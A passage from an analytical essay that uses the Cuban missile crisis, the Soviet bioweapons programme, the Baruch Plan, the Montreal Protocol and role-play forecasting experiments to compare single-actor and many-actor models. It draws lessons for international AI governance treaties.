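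### Events that neither leader ordered

On 27 October, the most dangerous day of the crisis, a Soviet missile shot down a U-2 over Cuba and killed its pilot, Rudolf Anderson. Kennedy first called it an escalation by the Soviet side, a natural conclusion if you assume the other state is one actor. But two Soviet generals in Cuba had given the order after failing to reach their commander, and nobody in Moscow had authorised it. The Soviet defence minister later told the commander that his men had been too hasty. The ExCom had decided to bomb an anti-aircraft site if a U-2 was shot down, but, as Krasner notes, Kennedy overruled that decision.

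On the same day, an American U-2 on a routine air-sampling flight near the North Pole got lost and entered Soviet airspace. Soviet fighters took off to intercept it, and American fighters carrying nuclear air-to-air missiles went up to bring it home. Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy the next day that his side could easily have taken such a plane for a nuclear bomber. Bendor and Hammond quote Kennedy's comment: "There is always some son-of-a-bitch who doesn't get the word".

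In this second incident, the pilot, his commanders and the president all wanted the plane to stay out of the Soviet Union. Many-actor models often get their results from conflicting goals, but a group with a shared goal can still do something that none of its members wants, because no member knows everything the others are doing. Bendor and Hammond think Allison should have separated these coordination problems from conflicts of interest.

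According to Krasner, the US Navy was forcing Soviet submarines to the surface while Kennedy and his advisers did not know that it had made contact with Soviet vessels. The Americans also did not know that each of the submarines that had sailed for Cuba carried a nuclear torpedo. There were dozens of short-range nuclear weapons on the island as well. Moscow had forbidden its commander there to use them without permission, but Soviet officers had shot down the U-2 without Moscow's permission, so the order might not have held during an invasion.

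Krasner concedes that Allison is more convincing about how governments carry out decisions than about how they make them, and the later evidence supports this. The two leaders' judgements explain most of the main choices but not the accidents, and an accident could have decided the outcome. Someone who modelled each side as a single actor could have understood fairly well what Kennedy and Khrushchev wanted, but would have estimated the risk of war poorly.

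### A fairer test

Allison may also have made the rational-actor model too easy to beat. Bendor and Hammond complain that his rational state mostly chooses alone, when each government's best move depended on the other's. They illustrate the point with a small game in which the Soviet Union decides whether to send missiles and the United States decides whether to search Cuba thoroughly or casually. The American payoffs are:

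| | Missiles sent | No missiles sent |
|---|---|---|
| Thorough search | 1 | −1 |
| Casual search | −1 | 2 |

The Soviet Union wants to send missiles only if the search is casual. Either side could exploit a predictable choice by the other, so in equilibrium both choose at random. Suppose the Soviet Union sends missiles with probability q. A thorough search is worth q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1 to the United States, and a casual one is worth −q + 2(1 − q) = 2 − 3q. These are equal when q is 0.6. Two fully rational states will therefore sometimes surprise each other, so the American intelligence report of September 1962 that predicted no missiles is not by itself evidence of a bureaucratic failure.

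They also dispute that organisations are clumsy. Routines let large groups do things that no individual could work out on the spot. Without them, there would have been no photographs of the missile sites and no blockade. A well-designed organisation can also be more reliable than its parts. The US Navy, for example, had several teams work separately on the same key component of its Polaris missile. If each of n teams succeeds with probability p, at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For three teams that each have a 50% chance, that probability is 87.5%.

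Forecasts are a better test than explanations written after the event. Analysts who treated the Soviet Union as one rational actor predicted a large bomber force in the mid-1950s and then a rapid build-up of intercontinental missiles. Neither appeared when expected. Allison argues that anyone who had looked at the Soviet Air Force's weak position and the Ground Forces' control of missiles would have predicted fewer of both.

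Allison's own forecast about a treaty was less accurate. In 1969 many analysts expected the two countries to agree not to build defences against ballistic missiles. Allison used the organisational model to argue that such a deal was much less likely than they thought, because it would virtually dismantle the Soviet organisation that ran those defences. The two countries signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty three years later, so the single-actor forecast of a treaty was right. But the treaty let each side keep a small number of interceptors, and the Soviet Union kept its system around Moscow. The bargaining model gave a better idea of these terms, since Allison had used it to predict that agreements are easier to reach when they leave powerful officials most of their power.

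In the preface to the second edition of *Essence of Decision*, Allison and Zelikow (1999) acknowledge that new evidence had shown that some of the original explanations were wrong. They rewrote most of the text but kept the three models. In *Understanding Decisionmaking, U.S. Foreign Policy, and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, the historian Barton Bernstein argues that the new edition fails to explain the crisis and leaves some of the first edition's conceptual problems unresolved.

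### Negotiating abroad and at home

The crisis ended with a bargain that the rational-actor explanation had ruled out. In Allison's version of that explanation, the United States could not trade its Jupiter nuclear missiles in Turkey for the Soviet missiles in Cuba, because a concession would tempt Moscow to ask for more and alarm the European allies. On the evening of 27 October, with only a handful of the president's advisers aware, Robert Kennedy told the Soviet ambassador that the Jupiters would leave within a few months, provided Moscow kept the arrangement secret.

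Kennedy made the choice himself, but the secrecy makes sense only if other people's reactions mattered. Putnam (1988), in *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, describes negotiators as playing two games at once, one with a foreign counterpart and one with the people at home whose approval they need. A deal is possible only if the two countries' "win-sets", the sets of agreements that would win approval at home, overlap. A public trade of the Jupiters might have fallen outside Kennedy's win-set because it would have angered Congress and the allies, whereas a secret trade did not need their approval.

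A negotiator with a small win-set can use it to demand better terms ("my legislature will never accept that"), but if both sides' win-sets are small, there may be no deal. In the nuclear test-ban talks after the crisis, Khrushchev offered up to three inspections a year on Soviet soil. The Americans came down to seven but had a sceptical Senate to persuade, and the two sides never agreed on a number. The treaty they signed in 1963 left underground tests legal and so needed no inspectors. To get it through the Senate, Kennedy promised the military chiefs that underground testing would continue.

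Divisions at home can also help governments reach international agreements. Putnam's main example is the Bonn summit of 1978, where the United States agreed to let its oil prices rise to world levels while West Germany and Japan agreed to stimulate their economies. Each government contained people who already wanted the policy it promised but were too weak to get it adopted without foreign pressure. A model with one actor per country would miss this deal, since each government in it would either want the policy anyway or need compensation to adopt it. Milne (2011), in *The 1968 Paris peace negotiations*, uses archives from the talks on the Vietnam War to challenge Putnam's theory.

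Putnam also distinguishes two ways of breaking an agreement, which can look the same from abroad. A government may sign and then cheat because it benefits from cheating, or its leaders may sign in good faith and then find that they cannot make their own side comply.

### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in April 1972, bans countries from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons. The Soviet Union signed at once. In 1973 its leaders ordered a large expansion of its biological weapons work, much of it in a new organisation, Biopreparat, that posed as a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people and worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated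 meat. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989.

The beginning of the programme looks like the work of a unified state that cheated. The country's top leaders approved and funded it. Arkady Shevchenko, a Soviet diplomat who defected in 1978, wrote that the military had been content for the country to sign the treaty because, without international controls, nobody would know what it did next, and that the Politburo agreed. A single-actor model predicts this, because the treaty provided for no routine inspections and cheating therefore carried little risk, as it did for the team with an undetected secret project in the two-team race.

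The Soviet government looks more divided in the later years. Many of the diplomats who defended its record did not know the truth. Mikhail Gorbachev, who led the country from 1985, knew of the programme, but a memo he received in 1990 gave only a partial account of it. Historians disagree about how far he controlled it. After the Russian president Boris Yeltsin ordered an end to offensive work in 1992, the military kept its main biological laboratories closed to foreign visitors. By then the people running the programme had institutes, careers and budgets to protect, as the organisational model would predict.

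The two readings call for different treaties. If a state is unified, inspections and penalties have to leave it worse off, on average, for cheating. If it would gain as much from a hidden programme as it would lose from an exposed one, a 50% chance of detection is enough to deter it. But suppose the decision lies with a ministry that gets all of the gain and bears only a quarter of the loss, because the rest falls on the country's diplomats, traders and taxpayers. The ministry will keep cheating until the chance of detection reaches 80%, so a treaty correctly calculated to deter a unified state would fail to deter it.

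Heavier penalties on the whole country may not help much, since they fall partly on the people who wanted to comply. It may do more good to make individual officials liable, to protect people like Pasechnik who report violations, and to give inspectors access to laboratories as well as ministries. Inspectors could then also tell a leader what his subordinates were hiding. None of this would stop a leader who had ordered the cheating, so a treaty partner that cannot tell whether the leader or his subordinates would be behind any cheating also needs a high chance of detecting it.

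## Two treaties: atomic energy in 1946 and the ozone layer in 1987

In 1946 the United States proposed an international authority that would own the dangerous parts of the atomic energy industry in every country. This was far more centralised than the Biological Weapons Convention, which left every government in charge of its own laboratories. The proposal failed within a year. In 1987 governments agreed to limit the chemicals that were thinning the ozone layer, and every member of the United Nations has since joined the treaty. Someone who treats humanity as one actor would expect both treaties to succeed, because both dealt with a danger to everybody that was far worse to suffer than to prevent. Anyone using a many-actor model has to explain why only the ozone treaty did.

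### An authority to own the atom

In January 1946 the US Secretary of State, James Byrnes, asked his deputy, Dean Acheson, to lead a committee on the control of atomic energy. A board of consultants did most of the thinking. David Lilienthal, who had run a large public power company, chaired the board, and its leading physicist was J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that built the bomb.

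*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* begins with three claims that American, British and Canadian leaders had made the previous November. Atomic bombs were more destructive than any earlier weapon, there was no adequate defence against them, and no country could keep a monopoly on them. Together these claims form the argument from common danger, which is that several countries would eventually have the bomb and all of them would be less safe.

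The consultants unanimously rejected the obvious remedy, a ban on the bomb policed by inspectors. Most of the steps in producing atomic fuel are also steps towards a bomb, so inspectors would have to watch every stage from the mine onwards. A single uranium separation plant might need 300 inspectors. They would also have to keep track of individual scientists, and they could not look for a process they did not know about. Few people with the right skills would want such a dreary job. The consultants called national rivalry "the heart of the difficulty", and any country that suspected a rival of cheating would have a strong reason to start its own secret programme.

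The Acheson-Lilienthal Report proposed taking the dangerous work away from nations. An Atomic Development Authority would own or lease the world's uranium and thorium, run the plants that could produce bomb material, and do its own research so that nobody could get ahead of it. Countries could keep safer activities, such as small research reactors. Inspection would be much simpler, because any uranium mine outside the Authority's control would be illegal, whatever its purpose. The Authority would also spread its plants around the world, so that if one government seized those on its soil, other countries would have plants on theirs to fall back on. The plan relied partly on the hope that mixing another isotope into reactor fuel ("denaturing" it) would make it useless for bombs. Other scientists soon attacked this idea, and it has not worked out.

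The consultants thought carefully about how rivals would behave once the Authority existed, but they left the question of how to establish it to diplomats. They wrote that the order of the steps "may be decisive for the acceptability" of the plan but would not affect whether it could work. The order depended on the nations' separate interests, which the consultants considered outside their task. They also assured American readers that the United States would still be well placed in atomic weapons if the plan broke down during the transition. Soviet officials could read this assurance because the report soon became public.

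### Baruch's terms and Gromyko's

President Harry Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the American proposal to the new UN Atomic Energy Commission. In his speech of 14 June 1946, *The Baruch Plan* (1946), Baruch told the delegates that they had to choose "between the quick and the dead". He kept the Authority and added "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators. Under his plan, the five permanent members of the Security Council could not use their vetoes to protect a country that broke the rules.

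The US Department of Energy's official history, *Negotiating International Control*, treats enforcement as Baruch's one major change. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), a study of the episode's lessons for AI governance, lists others. Baruch also left more of the mining and refining to private companies and made a survey of uranium and thorium one of the first steps.

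Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed a plain ban, under which countries would promise not to make or use atomic weapons and would destroy any they had within three months. Each country would punish violators under its own laws, and the Security Council veto would remain. In July, according to the N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control*, Gromyko told a closed meeting that the Council could also impose sanctions, but that the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection.

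The Soviet Union's stated position then softened. The historian David Holloway's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, published by the Wilson Center, describes the cables between Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov. In October a scientific adviser warned Molotov that the Soviet Union appeared to oppose any kind of verification. In November Stalin approved a call for permanent international inspection bodies within the Security Council system, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Holloway doesn't take this as a sign that the two men thought an agreement possible, or even desirable.

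At the end of December, ten of the Commission's twelve members voted for a report that included Baruch's proposals. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The vote achieved nothing, because the report then went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

### Who would give up what, and when

Each side's plan required the other to act first. Under Baruch's plan, outsiders would survey Soviet uranium early on, but America would stop making bombs only once the whole system of control was working. Henry Wallace, Truman's Secretary of Commerce, complained that the Soviets held just two cards, America's ignorance of their research and its ignorance of their uranium, and that Baruch wanted to see both before deciding whether to continue the game. Zaidi and Dafoe describe this sequence as a hidden American veto, because the United States could have withdrawn partway through having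 lost very little. Under Gromyko's plan, America would destroy its bombs before finding out whether anyone else was building them.

Some made-up numbers show how much the order matters. Suppose completed control is worth 5 to each side and an arms race is worth 0, but a side that goes first ends up at −4 if the other then withdraws. Going first makes sense only if the probability that the other side will follow through is above 4/9, or about 44%. If the exchange were split into ten equal steps, the first step would risk only 0.4, and a probability of about 7% would be enough against a partner who would cheat at once, though a patient one would wait for a later step. However, revealing the location of a uranium mine cannot be split into steps.

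Inspection caused a similar problem. In the two-team AI race, verification removed the gain from secret projects and had no drawbacks. In 1946 it could have endangered the country being inspected. American planners struggled to choose targets in the Soviet Union because they knew so little about it, and inspectors would have supplied the missing information. Several American generals wanted to attack before the Soviet Union got the bomb, and even the philosopher Bertrand Russell called for threatening it with war. The United States also had something to hide, since it had only about seven bombs, although one military plan from January 1946 assumed 196. Zaidi and Dafoe find it hard to imagine inspections that could have been thorough enough to satisfy Washington without seeming to Moscow like a threat to its existence.

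The argument from common danger also depends on both governments having feared an arms race. A government that expects to do well in a race is less likely to see it as a shared disaster, and many American officials expected to win. General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project, thought the Soviet Union lacked both the industry and the high-grade uranium to catch up soon. The American army was also shrinking, and the bomb looked like the cheapest way to deter a Soviet invasion of western Europe. Stalin had ordered a crash programme in August 1945 and believed he could catch up. He was right, and the first Soviet test, in August 1949, surprised most American analysts.

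### Politics in Washington and Moscow

Truman picked Baruch largely because Congress and conservatives would accept him, and soon regretted it. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for somebody else's report, which is one reason he wrote his own terms. He then spent much of his effort on the Security Council veto, although it hardly mattered. If a great power started building bombs in breach of the treaty, the real sanction would be war, which other countries could wage without the Council's permission. After telling the American public how important the veto was, Baruch had little room to compromise on it.

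Congress was also arguing over whether soldiers or civilians should run atomic energy at home. Zaidi and Dafoe think this damaged the international plan. Republicans who sided with the military on the domestic bill tended to follow the military's position on international control too, and the scientists who might have improved the plan spent their time lobbying for civilian control at home.

Internal disagreement mattered much less in Moscow, where Stalin decided atomic diplomacy himself. Domestic politics still mattered, because foreign inspectors travelling freely around the country might have weakened a government that depended on secrecy. For most purposes, though, one can model the Soviet side in 1946 as a single actor, whereas a model of the American side needs a president worried about Congress, a negotiator worried about his reputation, and generals who wanted to keep their best weapon.

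### Could the plan have succeeded?

Chace (1996), in *Sharing the Atom Bomb*, suggests that there might have been no Cold War if Acheson had succeeded. Zaidi and Dafoe think that several causes were each enough to make the plan fail, so clearer thinking and better diplomacy would probably not have saved it. Saving it might have taken a much larger change, such as Stalin dying in 1945, the two countries starting with equal forces, or leaders on both sides caring far more about the distant future.

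The Soviet evidence favours the pessimists. Forty years later Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up his own bomb, and that Stalin knew Truman would not give up America's. Replacing Baruch's plan with Acheson's would have removed the quarrel over the veto but kept the order of the steps and the inspectors, and Stalin objected to both. However, the pessimists have only one case, and the Soviet records of it are much thinner than the American ones. Stalin might also have responded differently to a better offer, which nobody made.

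Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) draws two lessons from the talks of 1946. The first, that talks can fail even when excellent people negotiate in good faith, is too kind to the negotiators. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, the American administration had lost whatever hope it had by the middle of the year and kept talking for propaganda, as the Soviets did. The second lesson, that a single powerful monopoly may be much harder to achieve than partial measures, holds up better. The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, carries out inspections but owns no mines and runs no power stations. The consultants had said inspection would not be enough by itself, and the agency has caught some violations and missed others.

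Pessimists about cooperation should be surprised that the only country with the bomb officially offered to give it up. Zaidi and Dafoe are amazed that the talks got as far as they did. The argument from common danger led to a radical plan within a year of Hiroshima, but it could not make the plan worth accepting for the people who had to sign it.

### The ozone treaty and its producers

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, are cheap, stable chemicals that manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs drift into the upper atmosphere and destroy ozone, which blocks the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Two years later, in Montreal, governments agreed to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. They later extended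 the agreement to more chemicals and replaced the cuts with a phase-out, which the rich countries largely finished by 1996.

The rich countries had an easy decision. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the protocol would cost America about $21 billion and bring it about $3.6 trillion in benefits, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. America would gain about $1.4 trillion even if it cut its CFCs alone, whereas a team that slows down alone in an AI race usually loses by doing so.

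The producers also came to accept regulation. DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, had fought it for years. But American companies feared a law that would bind them and not their European competitors, and by 1986 DuPont preferred an international limit. It was also developing substitutes, but these cost more than CFCs, so few customers would buy them while CFCs were legal. Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail* explains that the treaty assured chemical companies of a growing market for replacements. In 1988, after new measurements of ozone loss, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs.

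None of this gave poorer countries much reason to join. They had fewer cases of skin cancer to prevent and still had refrigerators to build. India was planning to expand its production of CFCs. If enough countries had done the same, factories could have moved to those countries and undone the cuts.

### Barrett's account of a self-enforcing treaty

No world government can force a country to sign a treaty or keep it, so the economist Scott Barrett asks which treaties are self-enforcing. A treaty is self-enforcing if every member does better by staying in and every outsider does better by staying out. Ideally, no country has a reason to stay out. *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) finds that when many countries share a problem, such treaties often achieve little beyond what each country would have done anyway.

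A simple example in the same spirit shows why. Take 100 identical countries. Banning a chemical costs a country 3.5 and gives every country, itself included, a benefit of 1. No country will act alone, since it would lose 2.5, but if all 100 act, each gains 96.5. Suppose the members of a treaty do whatever is best for them as a group. Three members would not ban the chemical, because each would pay 3.5 to get 3. Four would, because each would get 4. None of the four would leave, since the ban would then collapse. But the treaty stays at four members out of a possible 100, because a fifth country would pay 3.5 to gain only 1 more than it already gets for free from the other four countries' bans.

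The Montreal negotiators changed this calculation by restricting trade. Members could not buy CFCs from non-members, and later could not sell CFCs to them or import various products containing CFCs from them. *Negotiating the next climate change treaty* (Barrett, 2009) treats these restrictions as the main reason almost every country joined, as does Barrett's other work.

To see the effect, suppose that in the example a country loses 0.1 for every country with which the treaty stops it from trading. If j other countries have joined, staying out costs 0.1j in lost trade. Joining costs 2.5 for the ban and 0.1(99 − j) in lost trade with the remaining outsiders. Joining is therefore better when

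0.1j > 2.5 + 0.1(99 − j), which is the same as j > 62.

There are now two equilibria, one with nobody in the treaty and one with everybody in it. Once 63 countries have joined, the rest want to join too, and when all 100 are members, none loses any trade. At the start, countries need some assurance that enough others will join. The protocol provided this assurance by taking effect only after at least eleven countries, accounting for two thirds of the world's consumption, had ratified it.

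Threats to restrict trade are often not credible, because the country that carries them out also loses trade. Barrett argues that this threat was credible because, without restrictions, production would have moved to non-members and undone the members' cuts. The members therefore had their own reasons to impose the restrictions.

The threat alone would not have brought in every country. Suppose one poorer country in the example faces a net cost of 12 from the ban instead of 2.5. Even if every other country joins, it loses only 9.9 by staying out, so it does not join. A payment of slightly more than 2.1 would make joining worthwhile, and the other 99 countries would together gain 99 from its ban. In 1990 the parties created the Multilateral Fund, which pays poorer countries' extra costs of complying. Its first three-year budget was $160 million, with up to $80 million more if China and India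 joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Poorer countries also got about ten more years to make their cuts.

### Results

Countries have phased out about 99% of the ozone-depleting substances that the protocol controls. In 2022, a scientific panel convened by the United Nations and the World Meteorological Organization expected ozone to return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica.

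Economists disagree about how much of this to credit to the treaty. Some argued that countries had written down the cuts they would have made anyway, and the estimate that America would gain $1.4 trillion by acting alone shows that this is partly true. Swanson and Mason (2002), in *The Impact of International Environmental Agreements*, compared expected emissions with and without cooperation and concluded that the protocol had a real effect. Self-interest adequately explains the early cuts in rich countries, but it is a much weaker explanation for India's decision to give up its plans to expand. The effect of the trade restrictions is hard to isolate, because a threat that works seldom has to be carried out and because the fund began at about the same time as many of the poorer members joined.

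Cheating did happen. In 2018 scientists at an American government laboratory reported that emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, had been rising since about 2012. Other researchers used monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan to trace much of the increase to eastern China, where small factories had apparently gone back to using the chemical in foam. The Chinese authorities cracked down, and by 2019 emissions had fallen sharply. Researchers could detect the problem without entering Chinese factories, and the government had little reason to protect cheating it had not ordered.

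The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 limited rich countries' greenhouse gas emissions but had no penalty comparable to Montreal's for staying out or leaving. Without one, the United States never ratified the treaty and Canada withdrew. Copying Montreal's trade restrictions in a climate treaty would be difficult, because nearly every product takes energy to make and a threat to stop trading in nearly everything is hard to believe. *How to Enforce Climate Agreements with Trade Measures*, the Institute of Directors' reprint of an article by Barrett and his co-authors, therefore recommends separate agreements for particular industries.

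### Which of them AI resembles

| | Atomic energy in 1946 | CFCs in 1987 |
|---|---|---|
| Producers | One country with bombs, a second building them | A limited number of chemical companies, one with a quarter of the market |
| Substitutes | None for the bomb as a cheap deterrent | Dearer but workable for most uses |
| Observability | Secret sites, and inspection would reveal targets | Emissions measurable from other countries |
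| Military value | Possibly decisive | Almost none |

The 1946 attempt to control atomic energy failed although it involved fewer producers than the 1987 ozone treaty, so a small number of actors does not make agreement easy. The main obstacle in 1946 was the bomb's military value. It made the bomb hard to replace and inspection hard to accept, whereas countries could change refrigerants without weakening their defences.

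People who want a treaty on AI borrow from both cases. Guerreschi leads a Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI, which hopes that better negotiation will let it succeed where the original failed. The coalition is trying to win over people who might influence President Trump, including JD Vance and Sam Altman. Their support could spare the plan some of the trouble Baruch had in Washington, but the other governments would still need a schedule they could accept. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence* cites nuclear treaties and the Montreal Protocol as evidence that governments have done parts of this before, but warns that a treaty to stop superintelligence would not be a normal one.

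*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports that most researchers take the Baruch Plan as a warning. One group it reviews concludes that the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. Another wants to revive the idea of international control anyway.

Other writers reject the comparison. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025) points out that nuclear energy is a well-defined set of techniques using materials that only some countries have. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* objects that AI is a general-purpose technology, and that thinking of it as a bomb leads people to expect too much from efforts to stop its spread. Zaidi and Dafoe add that private companies lead AI development and that its dangers are harder to see. They also observe that extra bombs add little once a country can retaliate after any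 attack, whereas there is no obvious point at which more AI stops being useful. A country that is behind may therefore never feel it has enough.

AI has something in common with both cases. The handful of frontier developers depend on advanced chips from very few factories, so a treaty could restrict trade in something that outsiders need. Large data centres are hard to hide, but no monitoring station can detect what they are computing. A weaker model is also a poor substitute when a rival has a stronger one.

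Military value could also outweigh the trade restrictions that worked in Montreal. In the example with 100 countries, a country that stays out when all the others have joined loses 9.9, and joining costs it 2.5. If staying out also brings a military advantage worth 8, joining effectively costs 10.5, so the country stays out. A payment of 0.6 would make up the difference, but the other members would be paying a military rival to give up an advantage, and they would need to be able to check that it had. If they could not, some of them would want to leave the treaty too, whereas a country that kept making CFCs gave its neighbours no reason to make more of their own.

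## Forecasting experiments: a lone analyst against people playing the parties

People who explain the Baruch Plan or the Cuban missile crisis today already know how it ended, so they can easily fit almost any model to the facts. Predicting a conflict's outcome without that knowledge is harder. Kesten Green, a forecasting researcher then at Victoria University of Wellington, and J. Scott Armstrong of the Wharton School (not the Armstrong of the 2013 race model) compared several ways to make such predictions. In one, people play the parties to see how the conflict turns out.

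Few organisations used role-playing to forecast. In a 1987 survey of 59 professional forecasters, 85% said their organisations predicted competitors' moves by asking experts on the subject, 8% said they used formal game theory, and 7% role-playing. Contact Energy, a New Zealand electricity company, tried role-playing before the government split the rest of the old state monopoly into three companies. Its executives played the managers of the competing generators, but their behaviour in the game was so far from what they thought sensible that they ignored the result. One manager later told Green that the exercise had predicted the future, "as we were to find out to our cost".

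### Students, game theorists and role-players

*Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* (Green, 2002) used six real conflicts. Each came with a short description and a list of possible decisions, including the one the parties made. Some participants, mostly students, read the description and picked the decision they thought most likely. Game theorists did the same, drawing on their training. Green wrote to 558 addresses and received forecasts from 21 game theorists, who spent an average of nearly 40 minutes on each conflict.

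The role-players, also mostly students, each read one part and then the description, and met the people playing the other parts. In a dispute over nurses' pay, for example, two students played managers, two played union negotiators and one played a mediator. The two sides had to accept the mediator if they had not settled within half an hour. The players did not set out to forecast anything, but the group's decision counted as its forecast. If they ran out of time, they wrote down what they thought they would have decided.

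Averaged across the conflicts with equal weight, game theorists were right 37% of the time (99 forecasts), unaided participants 28% (207 forecasts), and role-players 64% (158 forecasts). Picking decisions at random would have been right 27% of the time.

The game theorists' lead over the unaided participants came from one conflict, in which the board of a drug company had to decide what to do about Panalba, a drug that was harming patients. Because the patients had no representative in the role-play and the directors shared a purpose, this was the closest the experiments came to a single actor choosing without opposition. It was also the only conflict in which game theorists beat role-players; they were right 84% of the time, against 76%. Armstrong (2002), in *Assessing game theory, role playing, and unaided judgment*, left this conflict out because the parties did not interact. In the other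 five conflicts, game theorists were right 28% of the time, no better than chance.

Commentators suggested that some kinds of conflict might suit game theory better than others. Green (2005), in *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts*, therefore added three of the kinds that game theorists had themselves tried to predict. He and Armstrong also asked 77 people, mostly academics and students, what they expected. The median guess was that game theorists would be right half the time and role-players 40%. Across the eight conflicts that involved interaction, the results were as follows:

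| Conflict | Chance | Students' judgement | Game theorists | Role-players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch artists' sit-in over state support | 17% | 5% | 6% | 29% |
| American football players' pay demand | 25% | 13% | 29% | 60% |
| Appliance maker's offer to a supermarket chain | 33% | 15% | 23% | 75% |
| Telephone company takeover | 25% | 29% | 0% | 40% |
| Steelmaker's investment | 33% | 35% | 22% | 59% |
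| Employee's pay grade | 25% | 35% | 43% | 60% |
| Iraq and Syria's dispute over the Euphrates | 33% | 51% | 75% | 90% |
| Nurses' pay | 33% | 64% | 50% | 82% |
| Average | 28% | 31% | 31% | 62% |

The averages come from 354 forecasts by students, 101 by game theorists and 105 by groups of role-players. Combining the forecasts widened the gap. The role-players' most common answer was right in seven of the eight conflicts, while the game theorists' was right in three.

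The experiments compare one person working out how several parties will respond to each other with several people playing the parties and responding. They don't show that many-actor models are better than single-actor ones, because game theory is a many-actor theory and everyone in the experiments knew who the parties were.

The steelmaker's investment is more directly relevant to aggregation, because the whole conflict took place inside one company. British Steel's managers, who were under political pressure and had conflicting interests, had to decide whether to buy no new plants, one or two. Most game theorists forecast that they would buy none, but they bought two, which was also the choice of 10 of the 17 groups of students who played the managers. One decision is weak evidence, but it suggests that predicting what a company will do can require predicting how several people within it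 will act.

Role-playing can also give a better idea of the risks even when it predicts the wrong outcome. Armstrong describes a negotiation over royalties between a forecasting institute and a publisher. The chance of a breakdown was 12% according to unaided judgement and 42% according to role-playing. Both methods made an agreement seem more likely, but the talks broke down. A negotiator who had the 42% figure would have had more reason to take precautions.

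### Thinking about each party in turn

Common advice for predicting a rival's behaviour is to put yourself in the rival's shoes. Green and Armstrong called this "role thinking" and tested it in *Role Thinking*. Each participant, working alone, considered how each party would see the situation and then predicted the decision. Across nine conflicts, 27 naval postgraduate students, whom the researchers counted as experts, made 101 forecasts and were right 31% of the time. Another 103 undergraduates made 107 forecasts and were right 33% of the time. Chance would have given 28%, and groups of novices who played the parties in the same conflicts were right 60% of the time.

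Naming the actors and thinking carefully about what each of them wants may therefore add very little to a forecast's accuracy. One possible reason is that small errors build up. Suppose the outcome depends on five moves, each a response to the one before. A forecaster who predicts each move with 80% accuracy gets the whole sequence right about 33% of the time (0.8⁵). With 90% accuracy, the figure is 59%. Nobody measured accuracy move by move, and I chose these percentages to resemble the results, but they show how a modest gain in predicting each response could nearly double the accuracy of the final forecast. A role-player has an actual offer or threat to respond to, while a lone analyst has to imagine it first.

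Green's thesis, *Forecasting Decisions in Conflicts*, found no sign that collaboration affected accuracy. This makes it less likely that the groups did better simply because several people worked on each forecast.

Psychologists have found something similar in simpler tasks. Behavioral Scientist's *Be Mindwise* describes experiments in which imagining another person's perspective did not make volunteers more accurate at judging, for example, what someone was feeling from a picture of their face. Nautilus' *Taking Another Person’s Perspective Doesn’t Help You Understand Them* (2018) recommends getting the person's perspective from them instead. For a forecaster, that might mean asking officials and engineers what they would do, though people hiding their plans have reason to mislead.

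This is a problem for writers of AI scenarios. A writer who replaces "humanity" with five developers and three governments, and writes a paragraph about the aims of each, has moved from a single-actor model to a many-actor one. But the writer still decides how each actor responds to the others, as the naval students did. Adding actors may make the forecast more believable without making it more accurate.

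A lone analyst can improve on unaided judgement by starting from history. In *Structured Analogies for Forecasting*, Green and Armstrong (2004) asked experts to list similar past conflicts, rate how similar each one was and say which outcome it pointed to. Green and Armstrong then used the outcome indicated by the closest analogy as the forecast. These forecasts were right 46% of the time, against 32% for experts using unaided judgement. Among experts who could think of at least two analogies and had direct experience of the closest, the forecasts were right 60% of the time, about as often as role-playing. The outcomes of past cases already reflect how real people responded to each other, so the analyst doesn't have to imagine those responses.

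The difficulty with AI is choosing which past case to compare it to. Experts will forecast failure for an AI treaty if they think it most resembles the Baruch Plan, but success if they think it most resembles the Montreal Protocol.

### How much weight the experiments can bear

Eight conflicts is a small sample, as Green acknowledges. But role-players beat game theorists in all eight, which would happen by chance only about once in 256 tries if the two methods were equally good. The eight conflicts still may not be typical. Researchers may pick conflicts because their outcomes were surprising, which would put analysts at a disadvantage. Armstrong and Green each checked for this by comparing easy conflicts with hard ones, and found that role-playing cut errors by about half in both groups.

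Only one of the eight disputes, the one between Iraq and Syria, was between governments. In 1975 Syria was filling the reservoir behind a new dam on the Euphrates, Iraq was threatening to bomb the dam, and both had troops massing on the border. Role-playing had its smallest lead in this dispute. Nine of ten role-playing groups correctly predicted that Syria would release more water, and so did six of eight game theorists. Structured analogies gave the right answer 11 times out of 12. The evidence that lone analysts predict badly comes mostly from disputes over pay and business, so it would be rash to assume that they do equally badly with arms races.

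The list of answers also made the task easier. For six of the eight conflicts, the researchers wrote it after the conflict had ended. In 1946 Acheson had no list of three outcomes that was guaranteed to include the real one. AI forecasters have to think of the possibilities themselves, and may miss the most important one.

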